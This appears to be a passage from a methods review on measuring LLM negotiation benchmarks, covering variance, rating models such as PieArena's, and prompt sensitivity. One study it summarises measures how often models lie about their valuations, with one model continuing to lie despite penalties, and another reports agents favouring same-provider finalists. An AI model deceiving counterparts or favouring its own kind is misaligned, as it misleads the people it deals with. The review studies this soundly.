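In a negotiation benchmark, the items are scenarios, and results also vary between opponents. The variance needs a term for the judge if the benchmark measures how often a model uses a tactic, but not if a program calculates the payoff. As an invented example that ignores interactions, suppose the standard deviation of the surplus share is 10 points between scenarios, 8 between opponents, 5 between wordings of the instructions and 20 between runs with everything else fixed. The variance of a model's average is then 10²/scenarios + 8²/opponents + 5²/wordings + 20²/negotiations, where each denominator is the total number used.

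| Scenarios | Opponents | Prompts | Repeats of each combination | Negotiations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 9.7 points |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 10,000 | 9.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 9.5 points |
| 50 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1,000 | 4.6 points |

The usual formula treats all 1,000 negotiations in the first design as independent and would give a standard error of about 0.7 points. Running ten times as many repeats barely changes the true error, but spreading the same 1,000 negotiations over more opponents and prompts halves it.

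The best design depends on the claim. A firm that will always use one prompt with one known supplier can ignore the opponent and prompt terms. For that firm, the standard error is 2.3 points with the first design and 0.7 points with the third, which uses 1,000 scenarios.

### Comparing models on the same scenarios

A comparison between two models can be much more precise than either model's average, because a hard scenario tends to lower both scores. If the standard errors are *SE*₁ and *SE*₂ and the correlation between the models' scores across scenarios is *r*, the standard error of the difference is

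√(*SE*₁² + *SE*₂² − 2*r* · *SE*₁ · *SE*₂)

Qwen2.5-72B leads GPT-4o mini by an average of 31 points over the five Scoreable Games. The standard errors of the two models' averages, calculated from the spread among games, are 11.3 and 8.0 points. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives the lead a standard error of 13.9 points and a 95% interval that includes zero. But the two models score low on mostly the same games (*r* = 0.90), so pairing their scores by game reduces the standard error to 5.3 points and narrows the interval to about 16 to 46 points. Pairing helps much less with Mistral-Small and GPT-4o mini, whose scores have a correlation of 0.16. The standard error of the difference between them falls only from 16.0 to 14.8 points.

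*TERMS-Bench* pairs its comparisons by reusing the same random draws for every model, but the conversations still diverge as soon as two models make different offers. Pairing therefore removes random variation between scenarios, but some random variation within the conversations remains.

When researchers test two models with the same opponents and prompts, any effect that is equal for both models cancels out of the difference between their scores. The difference still includes interactions, such as a prompt that suits one model and hurts the other. Researchers can't detect that kind of prompt effect with a single shared prompt, however many scenarios they use.

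### Many comparisons and the best of sixteen prompts

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested fourteen models, which can form 91 pairs. If all fourteen were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 4.5 false differences on average. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so a pair would need a p-value below about 0.0005. This makes real differences harder to detect, which is a good reason to choose a few important comparisons before running the test.

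The same problem affects the search for a good prompt. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested sixteen prompts with 20 runs per prompt. GPT-4o mini's lowest result, 5%, is too low to plausibly be chance. Its other fifteen results range from 25% to 65%, a spread of 40 points, but fifteen prompts that all had a true rate of 50% would have an average spread of about 39 points. Qwen2.5-72B's results range from 80% to 95%, which is narrower than chance alone would usually produce. The test is therefore good evidence that one prompt is bad for GPT-4o mini, but weak evidence about which of the others is best.

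Choosing the prompt with the highest score makes the problem worse. If fifteen prompts each had a true rate of 50% and were run 20 times, the highest observed rate would average about 69%. Scoring the chosen prompt on a fresh set of runs would remove this inflation.

Developers can exploit the same effect by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Messing cites research that found 27 private variants of Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its release. On his 4,676 matches, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 56 points of Elo, the Arena's rating scale, when scored by one judge with one prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduces the gain to 32 points.

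### What published error bars include

Recent studies differ widely in how they use repeats. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* runs each assignment three times. The bilateral-trade tournament has each pairing negotiate over each listing once, which covers more situations but leaves no repeats for measuring run-to-run noise. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 9,840 negotiations, but these are divided among nine models, three main sets of experiments and seven extensions, so the total is a poor guide to the precision of any one comparison.

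An error bar can also leave out most of the uncertainty. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of how well agents use a computer's command line, reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Messing reanalysed the results for 17 models, which form 16 adjacent pairs in the ranking. The published intervals did not overlap for four of those pairs. Once he included the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16. He advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

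## How pairings become a ranking

Running more negotiations narrows the error bar around a model's average, but the average still depends on which opponents the model faced. Adding or removing a few models can therefore reorder the others even if every payoff is correct and no model bargains differently.

### A hardliner's rank depends on the pool

Suppose two agents have 100 to divide, and each agent is either a hardliner or soft. Two hardliners never agree, so both get nothing. A hardliner takes 70 from a soft agent, who keeps 30. Two soft agents split evenly, at 50 each. If a fraction *h* of the opponents are hardliners, the averages are

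hardliner: 0 × *h* + 70 × (1 − *h*) = 70 − 70*h*

soft agent: 30 × *h* + 50 × (1 − *h*) = 50 − 20*h*

A hardliner averages more than a soft agent when 70 − 70*h* > 50 − 20*h*, or *h* < 0.4, where *h* is the hardliners' share of the pool. At a 20% share, a hardliner averages 56 and a soft agent 46. At 40% both average 42, and at 60% the hardliner averages 28 and the soft agent 38.

The threshold depends on how much a hardliner gains against soft opponents and loses against other hardliners, compared with a soft agent. Against a soft opponent, a hardliner gets 20 more than a soft agent would (70 instead of 50). Against another hardliner, it gets 30 less (0 instead of 30), so the threshold is 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. If hardliners could take only 60 from soft agents, leaving them 40, the gain would be 10 and the loss 40, so the threshold would fall to 20%.

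Including mirror-play, in which agents play themselves, also affects the ranking. In a round robin of ten agents without it, each hardliner meets one fewer hardliner than each soft agent does. The two types then tie when five of the ten agents are hardliners, instead of four with mirror-play.

Which type negotiates better depends on the opponents. If a benchmark publishes the average payoff for every pairing, a firm can weight those payoffs by how often it expects to meet each kind of opponent. A single ranking doesn't allow this.

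In MIT's competition, entrants from over 40 countries submitted agents for more than 180,000 negotiations. According to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), one agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. It struggled to claim value because other agents routinely walked away from it. The agent might have ranked much higher against opponents that tolerated those tactics.

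Opponents also affect prices when the two sides reach a deal. In Anthropic's Project Deal, sellers using Claude Opus 4.5 got an average of $24.18 from buyers using the smaller Haiku 4.5 and $18.63 from buyers using Opus, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Part of that $5.55 gap may come from differences in the goods, because among 161 items that sold in at least two runs of the market, Opus buyers paid only $2.45 less. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller effect for retail prices, where buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's paid about 2% more than buyers whose agent was equally capable.

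### What a single rating assumes

Many leaderboards replace averages with ratings, which give more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a score θ and predicts that

probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A program then finds the scores that best fit all the results at once. Elo, the system used in chess, makes the same kind of prediction but updates the ratings after each match, in proportion to how surprising the result was. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the matches.

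Both systems assume that one number per player is enough. If A beats B 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A will beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. It can't represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Suppose A takes 60 of the 100 against B, B takes 60 against C, and C takes 60 against A. All three average 50, so they would get equal ratings, and the ratings would predict an even split in every pairing. If C's developer then enters a second version of C that negotiates the same way, B has two opponents it does well against and A has two it does badly against. B's average rises to 53.3 and puts it first, while C stays at 50 and A falls to 46.7.

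The standard forms of both systems also ignore roles, so a model gets a higher rating if it happens to play the stronger role more often. Having every model play both roles equally often removes this advantage, but the rating is still an average over the roles, and may make a model that sells well and buys badly look mediocre at both.

In bargaining, ratings based on wins can also favor agents that earn less. In the first example, the hardliner beats every soft agent by 70 to 30 and draws with other hardliners at zero. Because it never loses, a win-based rating puts it first in any mixed pool, even one where it earns 28 on average and soft agents earn 38.

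### PieArena's scenarios and opponents

*PieArena* is the most thorough attempt so far to build a ranking that handles these problems. Its six scenarios come from negotiation courses for MBA students. (Teaching cases may also appear in models' training data, which is a separate risk.)

| Scenario | What the parties negotiate | Who plays |
|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | A job offer with several terms | Pairs of students, copies of the same model |
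| Hire Talent | A similar job offer | Different models, students against GPT-5 |
| IP License | An upfront payment and a bonus if regulators approve an invention | Different models |
| Service Quote | The price of a contractor's job | Different models |
| Main Street | The price of a small property | Students against GPT-5 |
| Site Purchase | A sale with incompatible conditions on future use | Copies of the same model, for screening |

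In IP License, different beliefs can create value. The firm thinks approval is unlikely, so it expects promising a large approval bonus to cost it little. The inventor is more optimistic and values that promise highly. Both can gain from a smaller upfront payment and a larger bonus.

Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and removed those that didn't respond reliably, which left 232. They first kept only the models that walked away in all six test runs of Site Purchase, where no acceptable deal exists. Of those, they kept only the models that reached a valid, profitable deal in all six runs of SnyderMed. Twenty passed both tests. They then removed unstable models and near-duplicates and added newer models, for a final pool of 13.

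This screening removes models that sign bad deals, which makes the pool more competent than the market. A firm's agent may well meet such counterparts, and an aggressive model would profit from them. Leaving out near-duplicates avoids the problem of the two Cs.

In each of the three cross-play scenarios, every model negotiated with each of the 12 others six times in each role, with the first speaker alternating, for a total of 2,808 scheduled negotiations. The researchers repeated the whole schedule in a "pro" mode, which gives every agent private modules that track the state of the talks and plan the next move.

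A model's rank can fall in pro mode because its opponents improve. GPT-5.2 dropped from third to ninth overall, although copies of it negotiating with each other did slightly better in SnyderMed with the modules than without them. The ratings and rankings below come from the ordinary mode.

### A ranking model for shares of the surplus

Zhu and colleagues rate the models by the share of the surplus each one gets instead of by wins, so a 55–45 split counts for less than a 90–10 split. Their model predicts A's share as

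share = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = (θ_A − θ_B) + γ*x* + φ

Here *x* is 1 if A speaks first and −1 if B does, γ is the effect of speaking first, and φ is the advantage of A's role in that scenario. Actual shares vary around the prediction according to a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The spread can differ between scenarios.

In Service Quote, the estimates are φ = 0.477 for the favoured role and γ = −0.158 for speaking first, so speaking first is a disadvantage. Between two equally rated models, the one in the favoured role would get about 58% of the surplus if it spoke first and 65% if it spoke second. The role's effect is larger than GPT-5's rating lead over the second-placed model. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, by contrast, buyers did better when they made the first offer, but speaking first doesn't always mean naming a price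 first.

To test the method, the researchers fitted it on some negotiations and predicted the shares in others.

| Ranking method | Average error in the predicted share |
|---|---|
| Elo | 16.9 points |
| Bradley–Terry, fitted to wins | 16.5 points |
| Bradley–Terry, rescaled to predict shares | 15.6 points |
| New model without role and speaking-order corrections | 15.9 points |
| New model with the corrections | 13.8 points |

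Without its corrections for role and speaking order, the new model does no better than rescaled Bradley–Terry, so the improvement seems to come mainly from those corrections. The older methods lacked them, and adding them might close much of the gap. Even the best method is off by almost 14 points on a typical negotiation, which is a large error for predicting a single deal.

The correction for roles is also the same for every model, but in the bilateral-trade tournament the seller's advantage was large between copies of o3 and almost absent between copies of DeepSeek-V3. Because *PieArena*'s schedule is balanced, such differences shouldn't distort the overall ranking much, but they would make predictions for a particular role less accurate.

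A bigger weakness is that the formula leaves out impasses, because a share exists only when the two sides reach a deal that creates a surplus. GPT-5.2 ranks third in Service Quote, but it reached a deal in only 88.2% of those negotiations. Counting impasses as zero would lower its average share from 51.0% to about 45.0% and put it ninth of the 13. The invented hardliner would benefit in the same way, since its many impasses would not count toward its ranking.

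### GPT-5 ranks first, third and eighth

The order of the models changes a great deal between scenarios. The table gives the ranks of six of the 13.

| Model | Service Quote | Hire Talent | IP License | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
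| o4-mini-high | 8 | 13 | 13 | 12 |

A firm would choose GPT-5 over Claude Opus 4.5 to haggle over prices, but might choose Opus to negotiate job offers. This reversal probably isn't due to chance. In Service Quote, GPT-5's rating is 0.46 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.58) and Opus's is −0.32 (−0.44 to −0.20). In the other two scenarios combined, Opus leads by 0.16, which is about 2.6 standard errors.

The pooled ranking is much less informative in the middle. Ratings are relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is fixed at zero. The models ranked third to ninth lie between 0.01 and −0.07, with intervals extending about 0.09 to either side, so their order could easily change in a rerun.

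Pooling also weights the scenarios unequally. Shares vary more in Hire Talent, so its intervals are about twice as wide as those for Service Quote, and the pooled model gives each Hire Talent negotiation roughly a quarter of the weight of a Service Quote negotiation. This may explain why Gemini 3 Pro, which does very well in Hire Talent, is third by plain average share across all the deals but seventh by rating. Weighting by precision makes sense for estimating a single underlying skill, but if the scenarios require different skills, a scenario with noisier results may matter just as much to a firm.

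To check the intervals, the researchers resampled the negotiations 500 times and refitted the rating model each time. The nominal 95% intervals covered the resampled results 97.3% of the time on average. But they resampled within the same pairings and scenarios, so the check doesn't show how much the ratings would change with new opponents or scenarios.

Zhu and colleagues argue that such an arena is harder to saturate than an exam, because opponents get stronger as models improve. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) identifies a limit to this. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) gives the same expected payoff, so models that all play close to equilibrium become indistinguishable. Haggling over a price isn't strictly zero-sum, since an impasse leaves both sides worse off, but the argument is still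 a reason to use multi-issue scenarios, where good players can get very different results.

### How the students did

*PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, opens with a claim to have built agents that outperform trained Yale MBAs, but the published results are more mixed.

In SnyderMed, students negotiated with each other and models with copies of themselves, so the comparison is of how much joint value each kind of pair created. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) did significantly better than the students, six did significantly worse, and four were not significantly different. With the extra modules, five did significantly better and none did significantly worse.

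In Main Street, students bargained with GPT-5 over a property, with $200,000 of surplus to divide. The researchers selected 68 deals to balance the conditions, and GPT-5 had the extra modules in half of them. Across all 68, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus, but it was always the buyer. In Service Quote, the role alone gives one of two equal models about 62%, so a similar advantage for buyers in Main Street could account for the whole gap. Swapping the roles, or having students play both sides, would show how much of GPT-5's lead is skill.

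Hire Talent avoided this problem by assigning students to both roles. The students had just received coaching on negotiations with several issues. Across 40 balanced deals, they got 53.8% of the surplus against GPT-5 with the extra modules, with an interval of 44.5% to 62.9%. That interval is compatible with a moderate advantage for either side, so the researchers claim only that they found no evidence of a medium or larger difference.

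The label "MBAs" is also imprecise, because the courses were open to other students. Only 28 of the 68 participants in Main Street and 18 of the 40 in Hire Talent reported being in an MBA programme. Since the students negotiated only with GPT-5, the results can't show where people would rank on the leaderboard of 13 models.

### The Yale analysis of 15,000 negotiations

*PieArena*, most of whose authors work at Yale, is easy to confuse with another Yale project. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 2026) describes that project, which ran 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The article doesn't name the researchers or the models, or report which model won.

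The numbers exactly match the bilateral-trade tournament by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, and they don't match *PieArena*, which ranks 13 models and has over 25,000 transcripts. Bergemann and Ghili are also at Yale. The analysis is therefore almost certainly their tournament, although the news item doesn't confirm it. If so, it is not a third study and adds no new evidence to the results already described.

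### Two votes out of 57,477

Even with a fixed pool, a few results can decide which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn people's votes into a ranking. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, dropped the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking.

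Dropping two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top of the ranking. In both dropped votes, the second-ranked version had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large influence because a vote's pull on a rating is proportional to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If the predicted probability of a win is 97%, a win has a pull of 0.03 and a loss has a pull of 0.97.

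This is a worst-case test. Nobody is likely to lose exactly those two votes by accident, but the test shows how narrow a lead is. Sports rankings can be fragile too, since dropping 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, was much sturdier. Changing its leader required dropping 92 of its 3,355 human votes (2.7%). Replacing human voters with LLM judges didn't make rankings consistently more or less fragile.

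Huang and colleagues didn't test payoffs, but the earlier figures from the bilateral-trade tournament show that close payoff rankings are fragile too. Among the sellers, GPT-4.1 led Gemini 2.5 Flash by only 0.2 points. Dropping about eight of Gemini's impasses, which count as zero, would reverse their order, and those impasses make up just 0.2% of the two models' results.

The top of that ranking is much more robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in second place, failed to reach agreement in 8.3% of its negotiations as a seller, or about 166. Dropping all of them would raise its score only to 72.6%, still below o3's 73.6%. When shares lie between 0 and 100%, one result among 2,000 can change a plain average by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Payoffs also carry more information than votes, and Huang and colleagues recommend collecting richer feedback than a binary choice.

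This protection is weaker in *PieArena*'s ranking, because the beta distribution gives extra influence to shares near 0 or 1. Between two equally rated models, a deal that leaves one side with nothing influences the ratings about six times as strongly as a deal that leaves that side with 20%. Zhu and colleagues report that very one-sided deals are common, so the same worst-case test is worth running on their data.

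### Opponents that favour their own provider

Rating models also assume that an opponent treats everyone alike. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) tests this in a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven language models with anonymised names talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two.

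The ranking covers 999 games and 49 models. Each model has a skill λ, and its predicted chance of winning a game is its λ divided by the sum of the λs of all seven players. This extends Bradley–Terry to larger groups and assumes that a model's skill is the same whoever else is playing. GPT-5.5 leads with 5.64, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 3.10.

Murphy looked at finals between models from different providers, adjusting for how popular each provider's finalists were in general. Voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own provider (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists. The estimates for Google (10.4 points), xAI (7.5) and Anthropic (3.7) were too uncertain to rule out zero.

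A finalist does better when more of the voters come from its own provider, and Murphy acknowledges that this calls the scoring model into question. The names were hidden, so the voters may have preferred a style of argument like their own. The provider effect could raise OpenAI's models as a group above the rest, but it doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, since both are OpenAI models.

An agent that votes for a speech by a model from its own provider in a low-stakes game might still refuse to pay that model a higher price in a negotiation. The possibility of such favoritism matters for *PieArena*, however, because OpenAI and xAI each supply four of its 13 models. GPT-5 meets three models from its own provider among its 12 opponents, while Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 meets none. Adding a term for same-provider pairings to the ranking model would show, from the existing negotiations, whether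 models concede more to others from the same provider.

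## Sensitivity to wording, format and information

Most of the rankings described so far come from a single set of written instructions. The models might have ranked differently under other instructions, but whether that counts against the benchmark depends on how the instructions differ.

### Paraphrases, instructions and changes to the game

Suppose a researcher tells the seller in the 40/60 game to "sell for as much as you can" in one run and to "get the highest price possible" in another. The seller's goal, information and moves are the same in both runs, so the second instruction is a paraphrase of the first. If the seller's share of the surplus rises from 50% to 60%, the difference is measurement error.

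Replacing "sell for as much as you can" with "be fair to both sides" gives the seller a new instruction. Telling the seller that the buyer's limit is 60, or cutting the talks from ten rounds to two, changes the game. A good agent should bargain differently in each of these cases, so a different score is a finding about bargaining rather than a measurement error.

One way to classify a change is to call it a paraphrase if a skilled human negotiator who fully understood both versions would have no reason to act differently.

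Researchers often group very different changes under "robustness". *When LLM Agents Negotiate* includes seven "design and robustness" extensions, none of which only rewords the prompt. One removes the verbal messages, another removes the cost of delay, and a third changes what the seller believes about the buyer. The sixteen prompts in the Scoreable Games replication also differ in more than wording, because they switch reasoning steps on and off.

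Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested sensitivity to wording, format and information in one bargaining game. Two copies of a model divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them, so each can get more by exaggerating. A claim more than 10% above the true value counts as a lie. The researchers varied the instructions over five levels, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, as well as the penalty for a false claim (0, 80 or 250) and the gap between the two true values. They ran each combination 20 times with each of six models, for a total of 5,400 negotiations.

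The penalty had the largest effect on lying. Its average slope, a standardised measure of how steeply lying changes from one level to the next, was 0.250, compared with 0.112 for the instructions and 0.034 for the gap in values. The researchers then added a formal and a conversational version of each instruction. Across the three wordings, the slope for the instructions was 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

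In this game, rewording an instruction mattered far less than changing what it asked for. But the check covered only one combination of penalty and values, and it compared only slopes, which would not change if a wording made every model lie 10 points more often at every level.

A stable score isn't always a good sign, either. With a penalty of 250, lying was certain to lose money, and five of the models almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B lied about as often as before. Treating stability as a merit would count this in Llama's favour, even though it seems to have ignored the rules of the game.

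### An "opponent" or a "partner"

Some changes are harder to classify because their role depends on how much the rest of the prompt leaves open. Suppose one version of a prompt calls the other side "your opponent" and another calls it "your partner". If the prompt also states that the seller's payoff is the price minus 40 and that nothing else counts, a skilled negotiator would ignore the label, and any effect on the price is measurement error. If the prompt only says "negotiate the sale of this object", the word "partner" suggests that the client wants to stay on good terms, so it works as an instruction.

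Renaming play money from dollars to euros should not change the outcome of a negotiation. But if the object is a used bicycle, a price of 200 is plausible in euros and absurdly low in rupees, so the agents can infer something about the market from the currency. The names of the parties should usually make no difference to a deal. If an agent concedes less to "Ahmed" than to "Anna", the difference adds measurement error to a benchmark ranking, and the same behavior could be discrimination if the agent negotiated with customers in a shop.

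The amount of text changed in a prompt does not show whether the game itself has changed. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiated contracts and then decided whether to honour them. Telling agents that they would deal with each other again was among the additions that most reduced broken contracts. This addition takes only one sentence, but it changes the game. Moving equivalent negotiations to a different setting, such as hotel cleaning or AI hosting, changed much more of the text but left the general pattern of behaviour the same.

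Language is the borderline case with the most data. *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,320 games run on Bianchi and colleagues' platform. Each of four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic played every other in both roles, 30 times per game and language. In the ultimatum game, one side proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. The buy-sell game has a surplus of 20, and the exchange game has the agents trade two resources.

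| Average result | English | Hindi | Punjabi | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum: acceptance rate | 93.1% | 88.3% | 86.7% | 84.4% |
| Ultimatum: opening offer, out of 100 | 43.3 | 45.1 | 38.0 | 43.2 |
| Buy-sell: seller's gain, out of 20 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Exchange: resources traded | 16.1 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.8 |

The lower acceptance rates in Punjabi and Gujarati, the low Punjabi offers and the larger trades in all three Indian languages are statistically significant, but the differences in the seller's gain, averaged across models, are not. GPT-4o, however, gained much less as a seller in Gujarati (13.3 to 16.5 of the 20) than in English (19.1 to 20.0), though it remained the strongest seller.

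The design doesn't completely isolate the effect of language. The rest of the prompt stayed in English, and only the non-English agents were told, "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly." The phrase "Negotiate accordingly" may also lead a model to imitate a presumed Punjabi bargaining style, which would make it an instruction about how to bargain. A control group told to bargain only in English would help separate these effects.

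Sinha and colleagues tested the wording of that sentence with two paraphrases and a version in each language's own script. In the ultimatum game, the acceptance rate in English stayed between 91.9% and 93.3%, and opening offers were always lowest in Punjabi. But under one paraphrase, the proposer won 70.8% of the decided Punjabi games, compared with 52.2% to 56.7% under the other wordings. Win rates may be more sensitive to wording because many divisions are close to even, so a small change in the offer can turn a draw or a narrow loss into a win.

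Whether the language effect is error depends on the claim being made. It is error in a general ranking of negotiators, but a firm whose customers bargain in Punjabi needs only the Punjabi results.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scorer?

Many studies have found that small changes to a prompt alter exam scores and change how models rank. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity comes from crude answer matching. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. The templates varied the wording and the answer format, such as letters or numbers for the options, but not the questions.

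On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the conventional scorer compares the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options. By this method, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge instead read the written answers and compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average rank correlation between templates, for four open models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. (A value of 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order.)

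An LLM judge isn't the only possible remedy. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either that scorer or an LLM judge.

The rankings were not stable on GPQA, the science exam, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. With all seven models it was 0.90, probably because the three added models differ more from the rest. A high correlation can therefore mean that the models are easy to tell apart, even if changes in wording still reorder those with similar scores.

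The argument applies to negotiations in which a program has to extract the deal from free text, and to the formatting failures that the Scoreable Games code recorded as leaked secrets. But better scoring can't remove differences in what the agents do. Even in the bilateral-trade tournament, where the program didn't have to interpret prose, a paraphrase that led sellers to make lower opening offers could have changed the price.

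A negotiation also builds on its first message, unlike a series of separate exam questions, so an early change can carry through to the deal. In the shopping experiment described earlier, about half of the difference in opening offers remained in the final price. Even in the exams, when people checked 50 GPQA questions, all twelve templates led to the same verdict on only 52% of them. The averages stayed stable because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

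A paraphrase biases a model's score only if it pushes the results of most negotiations in the same direction. If it raises some results and lowers others, it adds noise, which averages out over more negotiations.

The evidence on how often wording changes outcomes is mixed. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one agent asks another for money that the holder is instructed to keep. Across 1,049 games with fifteen agents, which agent held the money explained about half of the variation in the amount transferred, while which agent requested it explained only about 2%. Rewriting the requester's appeal left the outcomes equivalent. The paper acknowledges that the holder's strict instructions may explain this.

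Rewording had much larger effects in *Read and Ignore* (2026), where agents worked alone in public-service scenarios with open-ended instructions. In one scenario, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. Each rewording was run only ten times, but a difference between none and all of the runs is very unlikely to be chance.

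These tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but together with the lying experiment they suggest that paraphrasing a prompt matters less when the prompt states the goal exactly. When the goal is vague, the agent has to use the wording to infer what the client wants.

### Free conversation and structured protocols

Message format can affect both how agents bargain and how accurately a program scores them. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, compared free conversation with a structured protocol. They designed the protocol for A2A, Google's standard for messages between agents, and MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools. Both specify how to send messages but not what makes an offer valid.

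Two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. In the paper's main example, one agent gains 2 points per unit of A and 1 per unit of B, and the other has the opposite values. Giving each agent all of the good it prefers yields 400 points in total, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum.

The agents talked freely, sent offers in a fixed format, or used the fixed format with a checker that returned invalid messages to the sender. Each of two Llama models negotiated with copies of itself 30 times per condition. Efficiency is the joint gain in completed deals as a share of the maximum.

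| Model | Condition | Deals | Efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90.0% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format, checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
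| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format, checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The fixed format's advantage in deal rates comes mostly from scoring errors, at least for the smaller model. An early version of the scoring program found deals in only 70% of that model's free conversations. After the researchers improved the program and ran 30 new negotiations, the rate was 90%, though part of that rise could be chance. When they read the three remaining failures, they found that the agents had agreed in two, but in one the word "ACCEPT" was missing and in the other it was not on its own line. Counting those two deals raises the rate to about 97%, so free conversation trails the fixed format by at most one real failure in 30. This is the kind of error that Hua and colleagues describe, here occurring in a negotiation.

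This problem affects the efficiency results less. The fixed format raised efficiency by 7.4 points for Llama 4 Scout, about 3.5 standard errors, so it probably helped the agents find better trades. It had almost no effect on efficiency for Llama 3.1 8B.

Albayaydh and Zhao consider more consistent outcomes the checker's clearest benefit. For the smaller model, the checker cut the standard deviation from 15.2 to 8.3 points, which is unlikely to be chance. But the fixed format had first raised the standard deviation to 15.2 from 10.2 in free conversation. For the larger model, the checker's reduction from 6.6 to 5.8 is well within chance for samples of 30.

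Switching a benchmark from chat to structured offers changes both the game and the scorer. To separate these effects, researchers could have people score a sample of the free conversations by the same rules as the structured ones.

### How exact information can stop trades

Changing what agents know can alter scores far more than most paraphrases do. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied how much agents learned about each other's values and costs while keeping the other instructions the same. They tested ten models in three kinds of market, with each model playing against copies of itself.

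The largest losses came in an auction with no conversation. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time. A program pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price. The earlier pairs trade at the midpoint. In one condition, the agents know how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they also know every exact value and cost. The table shows the share of the possible gains that the agents achieved over 30 markets, for five of the ten models.

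| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 scores lowest of the five when agents know only the rankings and highest when they know the exact numbers.

Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and a seller's cost is 40. If both know this, the buyer might bid 45 and the seller might ask for 75, each hoping to take most of the surplus. They wouldn't trade, although any price between 40 and 80 would leave both better off. With exact numbers, sellers of all ten models asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers of nine models bid further below their values. The program still paired the right buyers and sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, the agents would have achieved over 99% of the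 possible gains.

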